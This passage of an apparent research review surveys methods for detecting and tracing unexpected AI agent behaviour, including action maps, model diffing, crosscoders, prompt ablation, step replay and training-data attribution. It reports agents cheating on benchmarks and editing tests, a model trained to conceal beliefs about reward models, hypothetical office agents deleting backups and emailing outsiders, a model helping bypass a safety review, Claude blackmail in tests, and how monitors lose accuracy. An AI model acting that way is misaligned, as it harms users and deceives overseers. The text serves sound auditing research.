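| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without subtracting the other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
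| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

If k of n actions are clear cases, the first clear case in a random order appears at position (n + 1)/(k + 1) on average. This gives about 6, 89 and 30, close to the values in the last row. A search therefore saves the most reading when the behaviour is uncommon.

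The comparison with other groups contributed less than the overall results suggest. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, ranking actions only by their density within the target group worked almost as well as the full method, because the misbehaving agents repeated the same trick often enough to form a dense cluster. Subtracting the other groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the position in the ranking without subtraction also varied widely (standard deviation 72). The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, probably because actions cluster by project instead of by purpose without them.

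These positions also help only if the reviewer is looking at the right group and recognises the misbehaviour. On Commit0, a reviewer would not know to start with MiniMax-M2.5, but reading the first action on each of the 15 lists would take little work. Recognising the misbehaviour is less certain, since Claude read the right action and saw nothing wrong. The researchers made each discovery in less than ten minutes after reading at most 12 actions, but they had built the tool. Processing the 11,855 actions from SWE-bench cost about $35.

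### What the map leaves out

A behaviour that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster. No comparison can reveal behaviour that all groups share equally.

The summaries hide other differences. Leaving out file names helps Hodoscope group similar actions from different projects, but for the office agent, "deleted a file / for freeing space" could describe deleting a temporary file or the only backup. The office testers would have to change the summary instructions so that each summary records whether the user had mentioned the file. The map also treats each action separately, so it could miss an agent that reads a confidential document and then emails its contents, if both actions are common on their own.

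Testers should treat a red cluster as a lead to confirm like any other, not as a statistical result. The densities count actions instead of runs, so one agent that repeats a command 50 times looks the same as 50 agents that each use it once. Many clusters also just reflect a harmless preference, such as a different way of debugging.

Researchers can also add what they find to the checklist of an automated monitor, but this can make the monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues took six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map and put them into the instructions of several monitors. They measured the probability that a monitor rates a cheating run as more suspicious than an honest one. Adding the examples raised this probability from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4-mini, which was a much better monitor to begin with. With the threshold set to give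 false alarms on 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of cheating runs without the examples and 58% with them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples made it focus on those patterns and rely less on its own judgement.

### Describing differences in words

Language models can also propose differences directly as sentences. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this that need only the models' answers. Both methods start by giving the same 1,000 real user prompts to the two models being studied.

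In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar differences, and the language model condenses each group into a sentence such as "Provides short and concise answers". The software drops a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model.

The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads both sets of answers, and the software counts how often each feature is active for each set. A language model then describes the features whose counts differ most between the two sets. The features come from the model that reads the answers, so the method needs no access to the internals of the models under test.

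The researchers tested every sentence on 500 new prompts. A judge model, which didn't know which model the sentence referred to, chose the answer that fitted it better or replied that neither did. This gave two measures:

frequency = share of prompts on which the judge chose an answer

accuracy = share of those choices that agreed with the sentence

Together they determine how much more often the judge agreed with the sentence than disagreed with it:

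net difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A sentence that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right has the same net difference, 10 percentage points, as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The first describes a rare but reliable sign and the second a slight general tendency, so testers should look at both how often a sentence applies and how often it is right.

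Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on three pairs of models. One pair was a stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. Both methods revealed undocumented changes in formatting, which the researchers confirmed by searching the text. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The first method produced the description that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The autoencoder method showed an increase in pipe and hyphen characters, which make up such tables.

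The second pair was a Qwen model before and after training on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The first method's sentence describing this advice applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but it identified the right model every time it applied. Only the first method detected that the trained model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

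Neither method found the intended difference in the third pair. Researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume that its user is a woman, but this assumption was never stated in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. Both methods instead found that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the training.

Overall, the two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and other language models' ratings of how interesting the sentences were. The first gave broader descriptions, and the judge usually confirmed more of its sentences against the original answers. Three pairs of models are too few to establish which method is better, but these results give testers little reason to start with the more complicated one.

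### How many proposals survive a blind test

A language model that has to name a difference will name one even if there is none. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, measured how many such proposed differences also appear in new answers. For each group of related prompts, one language model read about 20 pairs of answers from the two models being compared and proposed a difference. A second language model used this description to score new answers without being told which model had written them. A proposal passed if the scores separated the two compared models better than chance, after a correction for the number of proposals.

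The researchers compared models before and after three kinds of change. The table gives the average number of surviving proposals over three runs.

| Change to the model | Prompts about values and personality (135 proposals) | Completions about people and other subjects (50 proposals) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 proposals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's written reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
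| Editing ten facts directly in the weights | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

In the first column, the share of proposals that failed ranged from 20% to 100%, so proposals that haven't been through such a test are unreliable. The last row shows that the result also depends heavily on the prompts. Removing Harry Potter seemed to have no side effects when the prompts were questions about values, but with the completions, the changed model left blanks or assigned people the wrong roles slightly more often.

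The fact-editing experiment produced a result that a checklist would miss. The edited model drifted into talking about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts was about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional personality test, based on the model's probability of answering "yes" or "no", showed almost no change.

Proposals that pass the test are still imprecise. They often combine several traits in one long sentence, and the test shows only that the sentence as a whole helps to tell the models apart, so some of its clauses may be wrong. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method can miss rare failures because it examines typical answers. However, it costs only about 9 cents per proposal.

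### Features found in only one model

Testers who have the models' weights can also compare the models' internal activity. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single set of features for two models. Each feature i has a direction in each model's internal activity, and the lengths of these directions show how strongly the feature contributes to each model. The share that belongs to model A is

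Rᵢ = |dᵢ(A)| / (|dᵢ(A)| + |dᵢ(B)|)

A value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means that only model A has it.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features because these help it reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other's reconstruction. On artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the concepts unique to one model but also produced more false positives.

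Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. When they strengthened the feature, Qwen gave a propaganda-like answer, and when they weakened it, a more truthful one. A Llama feature had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. In another comparison, strengthening a feature of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B made it refuse to give a sandwich recipe because of copyright. The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected, because earlier research had already led Jiralerspong and Bricken to suspect the political ones.

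These are a few examples from thousands of features. Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers filtered these features for potentially worrying descriptions before testing any. The results also varied between five training runs with different settings or random seeds. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, while narrower features about Chinese politics appeared in two or three.

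*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains one cause of false positives. Training can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and the software may then report a new feature when the model has only changed how it represents an old one. The survey recommends treating a feature that appears in only one model as a hypothesis. Even a correct result concerns how a model represents a concept, not whether it knows the concept; Llama, for example, can also discuss the Chinese Communist Party.

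### Small shifts in probability

A method called Diff Mining needs less access. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of a model before and after further training. A logit is the score that a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the change is

Δ(v, x) = logit after training − logit before training

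The method calculates this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position it records the 100 tokens whose logits have risen most, then ranks all tokens by how often they are recorded. Training a model on documents about cakes may slightly raise the logit for "cake" even in a text about football. The increase may be too small for the word to appear in the model's answers, but it can add up over 30,000 positions.

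Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) score highly, and then to conceal those beliefs. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another belief. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

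That is impressive for a method that works without asking the model any questions, but the researchers had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens. A tester without that list would learn little from "math" or "Tech". The tokens indicate which subjects to investigate but not how the model's behaviour has changed. They also depend on the texts. For example, a belief about colour words in Spanish answers became visible only with Spanish or multilingual text.

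In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) found kinds of text on which one model predicts words better than another. For about 80 million words, they combined an embedding of each word in its context with the probability that each model gave it, then used a sparse autoencoder to group similar cases. Larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling, for example. Two models whose overall predictions were almost equally good still differed on particular kinds of formatting and grammar. A language model labelled the groups, and Tjuatja and Neubig corrected some labels by hand and discarded groups that made no sense. These differences are in how well models predict other people's text, so they may not affect what an agent does.

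### Readable traces of narrow training

Further training on a single subject can leave such a strong trace that researchers can identify the subject from text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave a model and its further-trained version the openings of 10,000 web texts. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal activity, halfway through the network for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions they calculated

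δ = average of (activations after training − activations before training)

When they translated δ into tokens, many of the tokens were related to the training subject. When they added a multiple of δ to the activations while the model was writing, it produced text that resembled its training data. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

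The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With the results and up to five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models and described the training in detail for 30%. Without the results, the best agent identified the subject for 39% and described the training in detail for 1%, even with 50 questions.

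Minder and colleagues treat this success partly as a warning, because researchers often test their tools on such narrowly trained models, whose training may be unusually easy to detect. If every training text is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always expecting cakes. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts greatly weakened the traces. When there were as many unrelated texts as training texts, no agent's grades averaged above 2 out of 5. Ordinary training for conversation left few traces or none. The 91% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a commercial model.

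The same caution applies to the Qwen model that gave risky financial advice, since its training was similarly narrow. Kocher and colleagues diluted the training data with up to two unrelated texts for each training text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation-based method at every mixture they tried.

### Choosing a search and reviewing its results

Access often decides the choice:

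| Method | What testers need | Common false or trivial leads |
|---|---|---|
| Map of actions | Traces from at least two groups | Harmless differences in working style |
| Differences described in words | Both models' answers to the same prompts | Formatting, length and vague descriptions |
| Diff Mining | The logits of both models, which must share a token vocabulary | Tokens with no clear link to a behaviour |
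| Crosscoders | The internal activity of both models | Shared concepts that the models represent differently |

The first two methods work with hosted models and can detect the effects of anything in the system, including its prompt and tools. If the office company changed only the prompt, comparing the two agents' models on web texts would show no difference, because the models would be the same. But the company can't find a tendency in the traces if none of its scenarios triggers it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the Gemma model's internal activity could plausibly have revealed its assumption about the user.

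Nobody has measured the share of false leads for all these methods on the same models, so it isn't clear which wastes the least reviewer time. The share also depends on how much has really changed, as the range from 20% to 100% in the blind tests shows. Training a crosscoder takes far more work than the other methods, and most of the features it flags are false leads, so it makes sense for the company to start with the traces it already has.

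A statistical test can rule out proposed differences that the data don't support, but it can't show which of the rest matter. The new version of Gemini used tables in 13.9% of its answers, while harmful advice distinguished the two Qwen models on 3.4% of prompts. A ranking by frequency would put the tables first. A person has to judge that harmful advice is more important, and decide whether an unusual action is cheating or just a different way of working.

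The office testers could keep their 40 labels for the main comparison and separately review the top 20 actions on a Hodoscope list for the new model. If they noticed emails to outsiders, they would add a label for such emails and run both agents on new scenarios.

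## Does a flagged difference show where the behaviour came from?

The office testers now have good evidence that the new model deletes unmentioned backups more often than the old one. Their managers will want to know whether anybody told it to, but the comparison can't show that. A flagged difference shows that the behaviour depends on something that differs between the system and the baseline, which could be a stage of training or a sentence in the prompt.

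The behaviour can also come from an old instruction. Suppose the prompts of both office agents have always contained the line "remove superseded copies when a drive is full", which the old model mostly ignored and the new one follows. The agents differ only in their models, but the deletions still come from an explicit instruction in both prompts.

Whether a comparison flags a behaviour and whether that behaviour has an explicit source are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

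| | Explicit source | No explicit source found |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | The new coding agent edits test files because someone added a line about updating old tests to its prompt | GPT-5.1 mentions goblins much more often than its predecessor |
| Not flagged | Both office agents copy the office manager into every email because both prompts require it | Two agents that run on the same model both plot a sine wave instead of the user's data when they convert a program to MATLAB |

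*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the sine wave habit in one of the language models it studied. The habit also appeared with other requests for MATLAB code, but never with R or JavaScript. Testers who compared two prompts for that model would see the habit with both and flag no difference, although nobody seems to have asked for it.

A comparison can point to an explicit source if the baseline lacks exactly one written instruction. It can't show that there is no explicit source, because it doesn't test the instructions that both systems have. A flagged difference can also result from an instruction that only the baseline has. For example, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instructions that suppress mentions of goblins. Anyone who used the standard version as the baseline would probably flag mentions of goblins in the version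 with fewer instructions.

### Removing one text at a time

To look for an explicit source, testers read every text the system receives and list the passages that might call for the behaviour. They then remove or rewrite one passage, rerun the system on scenarios where the behaviour occurs, and measure how much its rate changes. As with any removed part, they should put neutral text of the same length in the gap:

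effect of a passage = P(b | passage in place) − P(b | neutral text in its place)

An experiment in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) separates the effect of a prompt's length from that of its content. The small model Qwen3-4B scored 22.9 on a test of multi-step tool use with the default prompt and 37.5 with a prompt about twice as long that contained extra instructions. With the default prompt repeated to almost the same length as the longer one, it scored 23.6. Each figure comes from one run, and such scores can vary by up to 3 points, but the gain from the instructions was far larger.

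Neutral text can itself change behaviour. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) gave simulated financial agents a legal notice at every step, with no instructions about behaviour. The notice made the agents stray slightly further from their assigned personas, by 0.003 to 0.045 on the benchmark's scale (p = 0.041). Repeating the agents' real mandate changed the same measure by 0.11 for one persona and by 0.17 in the opposite direction for another. Testers should therefore compare the system with the placebo version as well as the unedited one. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tests both a short neutral replacement for a model's earlier replies and one repeated to the original length, so the effect of length can be measured.

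Some behaviour changes after almost any edit. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose protagonist changed from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. To check for this, testers can also edit an unrelated passage of the same length as the candidate. If that changes the rate of the behaviour as much as removing the candidate does, they have no evidence that the candidate matters.

A flagged difference can be traced to one change only if everything else stayed the same. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes two studies in which one model led people through the same career-reflection activities under two different prompts. The participants also changed between the studies, so the researchers could not tell whether differences in the agent's behaviour came from the prompt, the participants or both.

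### When either of two texts is enough

Suppose that the description of the office agent's storage tool also recommends removing old backups. The testers take the 40 scenarios with a full drive, in which the new model deleted an unmentioned backup 25% of the time, and run four versions of the agent five times on each. The results below are invented:

| Line in the prompt | Sentence in the tool description | Runs with a deletion |
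|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Replaced | Present | 48 of 200 (24%) |
| Present | Replaced | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Replaced | Replaced | 10 of 200 (5%) |

As with the coding agent's two instructions to update old tests, either text is enough on its own, so replacing only one changes almost nothing. Replacing both lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, to the old model's rate on these scenarios.

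*CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a study of losses caused by financial agents, calls this problem overdetermination. Its practical solution is to find the smallest set of messages that removes the loss when they are repaired together. For the office agent, the equivalent is the smallest set of passages that stops the extra deletions when they are removed together, and that set contains both texts.

If a behaviour needs two texts together, removal misleads in the other direction. Removing either one stops the behaviour, so each seems to explain all of it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, divides the credit between interacting steps of a run with the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every combination of the others. The same calculation works for texts. If v is the rate of the behaviour with a given set of texts in place, then with two texts, A and B,

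credit of A = ½ [v(A alone) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(B alone)]

For the office agent, the prompt line gets ½ (25 − 5) + ½ (25 − 24) = 10.5 points and the tool description gets 9.5, which add up to the full 20. Shah tested the Shapley method on an artificial three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Testing one step at a time overstated the correct total effect of 0.91. The Shapley method gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant third step almost nothing.

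Testing every combination of 10 passages would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the agent. Testers can instead start by replacing all 10 at once. If the rate of the behaviour hardly changes, the passages probably don't explain it. If the rate falls, the testers can restore each passage on its own to find any that are sufficient alone, and remove each one from the original to find any that are necessary. This takes 22 versions, including the original and the one with everything replaced. It can still miss a passage that works only alongside another and has a substitute, so the testers should then check that removing the passages they have identified stops the behaviour.

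### Changing one step of a run

Testers can also look for the step that caused the behaviour by changing what the agent did partway through a run. Reading the transcript is a poor way to find that step. Shah reports that the best methods identify it only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failures by groups of agents.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test such diagnoses by acting on them. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and recalling products. A second model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue by itself. It does this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action:

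causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

The subtraction matters because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. When the researchers picked steps at random and replayed the original action, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. The subtraction can also show that a change made the agent do worse. In one run, the agent failed because of a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Several models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once after its original action. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes out of five when it repeated its original refund.

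Across 62 failures, the causal repair of the 13 models ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 percentage points. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the ranking is weak evidence that any model is better than another.

Canale and Soulis emphasise that a successful repair doesn't identify where a failure began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can lead to success. Likewise, if the office testers replace a deletion with a command to inspect the folder, the agent may leave the backup alone. The testers would have found a way to prevent the deletion without finding the line in the prompt that called for it.

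### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellowship programme automated the search for what in a prompt causes a behaviour. Their program, CHIVE, gives a model tens of thousands of prompts and samples 30 responses to each. A second model picks out unexpected behaviour and proposes causes, then tests them in 5 to 15 experiments. Each experiment edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate model judges whether the results support the explanation.

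In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B was given a short program that generates random numbers. It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The program's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names and in 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b".

An investigation costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus, and less than a tenth of that with some cheaper models. The researchers counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15. With 30 responses on each side, chance can change a rate near 50% by about 25 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to produce a 50-point change, but an edit counted as ineffective could still have a moderate effect. The researchers warn that many of the written explanations are probably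 partly wrong, and they rely only on the measured results of the edits.

CHIVE traced some behaviour to written instructions. One model invented a file name for a tool call because its prompt required "NO other text" in the reply. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Another model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review. CHIVE traced this to a line telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

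Neither instruction counts as an explicit source, because a source must be about as specific as the behaviour, and a request to be bold doesn't mention bypassing a safety review. Editing a text shows whether a behaviour depends on it, but a person still has to read the text to decide whether it calls for the behaviour. A prompt may also call for something the model would have done anyway, in which case removing the instruction changes nothing.

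Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help identify the causes of its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity, or a model trained to describe that activity in words. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same for two models under study and for predictors from three companies. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The descriptions in words stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

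This is good evidence that the tools add little when the cause is a simple feature of the prompt. It is weaker evidence about more complicated behaviour, such as a model trying to fool its grader, because CHIVE mostly found fairly simple behaviour, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. In a blog post of the same title, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. If a tool detects the idea of saving space just before the office agent deletes a backup, the testers should still edit the prompt and see whether the deletions stop.

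### Tracing a behaviour to training data

If the behaviour continues after the testers replace every relevant text, training is the most likely remaining explanation. Training data is not an explicit source in the sense used here, but tracing a behaviour to it can explain the behaviour and may lead to something people wrote, such as a grader's instructions.

The most direct test would be to retrain the model without one training example and see whether the behaviour disappears. Doing this for every example is impossible with a large model. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

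influence of example z on output q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's prediction error, and its gradient, ∇L, measures how the error changes with each weight. The matrix H describes how that gradient changes as the weights change. The score is high if the weight changes that help the model predict z would also help it produce q. H is too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

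Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) checked such estimates by retraining. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and examined cases that only the model trained on those sentences got right. The 10 training examples with the highest influence scores should have come mostly from the removed sentences. With the largest training set, up to 86% did for one grammatical pattern, but no more than 30% for another. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other examples were related, such as sentences that mentioned Paris but not France.

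Their retraining also showed how widely a fact can be spread through the data. A model trained on Wikipedia knew 20.5% of the facts that Wikipedia supported well. After the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of each known fact, and many that mentioned only one, a new model still scored 17.3%. Some of the remaining score may come from lucky guesses, but removing the obvious sources doesn't always remove the knowledge. The experiments took 1,730 hours on graphics processors, including failed runs, for models far smaller than those in current agents.

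The estimates are also less reliable when many documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%. The researchers found that the methods averaged the few informative words in each document with the rest of its text. Part of the problem is fixable, because changing the error measure and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

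A high influence score suggests that a training example contributed to a behaviour, but confirming this requires changing the data and retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the estimates only weakly matched the effect of removing or reweighting examples. Different methods can also pick out different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose the method that supports a desired claim, so researchers should report every method they tried.

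### A case confirmed by retraining

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) started with a paired comparison and traced the difference in behaviour to the training data responsible. They studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its data and intermediate versions. The baseline was the model before preference training, and the system was the same model afterwards. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to favour one over the other.

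The later version complied in 7.6% of its responses to a set of harmful requests with a harmless condition added, such as "no more than 50 words". The earlier version almost never complied with these requests. Without the condition, both versions nearly always refused.

To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activity differed between a harmful answer and a harmless one. They calculated the same difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,341 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely they matched the first measurement. In many of the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Nobody had added these pairs deliberately. An automated process had collected answers from 20 models, and GPT-4o had scored them against a rubric.

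The researchers then removed the top 30,000 pairs, or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated the preference training. As a placebo, they did the same with 30,000 random pairs. The table gives the share of harmful responses:

| Pairs changed | Removed | Answers swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9% | 1.7% |

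The top-ranked pairs clearly contributed to the behaviour, but the placebo of random swaps produced nearly half of the fall from 7.6% to 1.7%. Removing smaller random sets gave rates of 6.8% and 8.2%, so retraining by itself seems to shift the rate by about a point. The result concerns a large group of pairs, about 8% of the data, and doesn't identify a particular pair as the cause.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with this method, $320 with a method based on gradients and $500 with a language model as judge. Retraining is the larger obstacle, because each check needed another full round of preference training and the main comparison covered 24 combinations of method, number of pairs and type of change. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model with the necessary data and checkpoints. Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial model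 whose developer keeps its data and checkpoints private.

### What developers can establish about their largest models

Developers have access to their own data but usually publish less decisive evidence. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins began with the prompt for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, so a response with it contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as one without it. The prompt could not fully explain the behaviour, because a third of the mentions occurred elsewhere.

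OpenAI then compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training problems that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, and many examples in the later training data for GPT-5.5 contained the words. These findings make the reward a very plausible origin. But OpenAI did not report retraining a model with only that reward removed, which would have measured how much of the habit the reward caused.

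Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios: training for good behaviour had accidentally rewarded blackmail, other training had generalised badly, or safety training had left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. The researchers now think the gap was largely responsible, because Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, while the blackmail scenarios involved an agent.

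Their evidence comes from changing the training. Adding documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Alignment also continued to improve during later reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that this stage caused the problem. The drop in blackmail is weaker evidence about the origin, because the new documents could suppress blackmail whatever had caused it. For the same reason, a repaired run in ReplayRCA doesn't identify the original mistake.

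A separate experiment makes their explanation more plausible. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. More documents about misbehaving AI increased misaligned behaviour, while more documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effects shrank after further training but did not disappear. The experiment doesn't show how much text about AI contributed to blackmail by Claude.

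For large models, researchers can sometimes show that a type of data or a reward contributed to a behaviour. They usually can't trace the behaviour to individual documents, and outside testers often can't examine the training at all.

### Reporting a search that found nothing

Finding no explicit source for a behaviour is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose the testers initially think there is a 50% chance that an explicit source exists. If their search would find an existing source 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, the chance is still 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. The testers can roughly estimate how good their search is by asking a colleague to hide a few instructions in copies of the system and counting how many they find.

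Suppose the office testers confirm that the new model sometimes emails documents to outsiders, and find no instruction that explains it. Their report should contain at least these details, again with invented numbers:

| What to report | Entry for "emails a document to an outsider" |
|---|---|
| Sources checked | The full prompt, all tool descriptions, the surrounding code and the office handbook attached to the tasks |
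| Edits run | Eight passages replaced one at a time and all together, plus one placebo edit, with 200 runs of each version |
| Effects measured | With all eight replaced, the rate fell from 9% to 8% (95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.5 points to a rise of 4.5) |
| Sources unavailable | The model's training data and rewards, the developer's internal specification, and any text that the provider adds to the prompt |

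The confidence interval for this search includes a fall of 6.5 points, so the eight passages could still account for more than two-thirds of the emails. Narrowing the margin to about 2 points either way would take roughly 1,500 runs of each version.

More runs can't rule out an instruction in a source the testers couldn't read. The testers can report that they found no instruction to email outsiders in the prompt, tool descriptions, code or handbook, but the developer's specification might still call for it, so they can't conclude that nobody programmed the behaviour.
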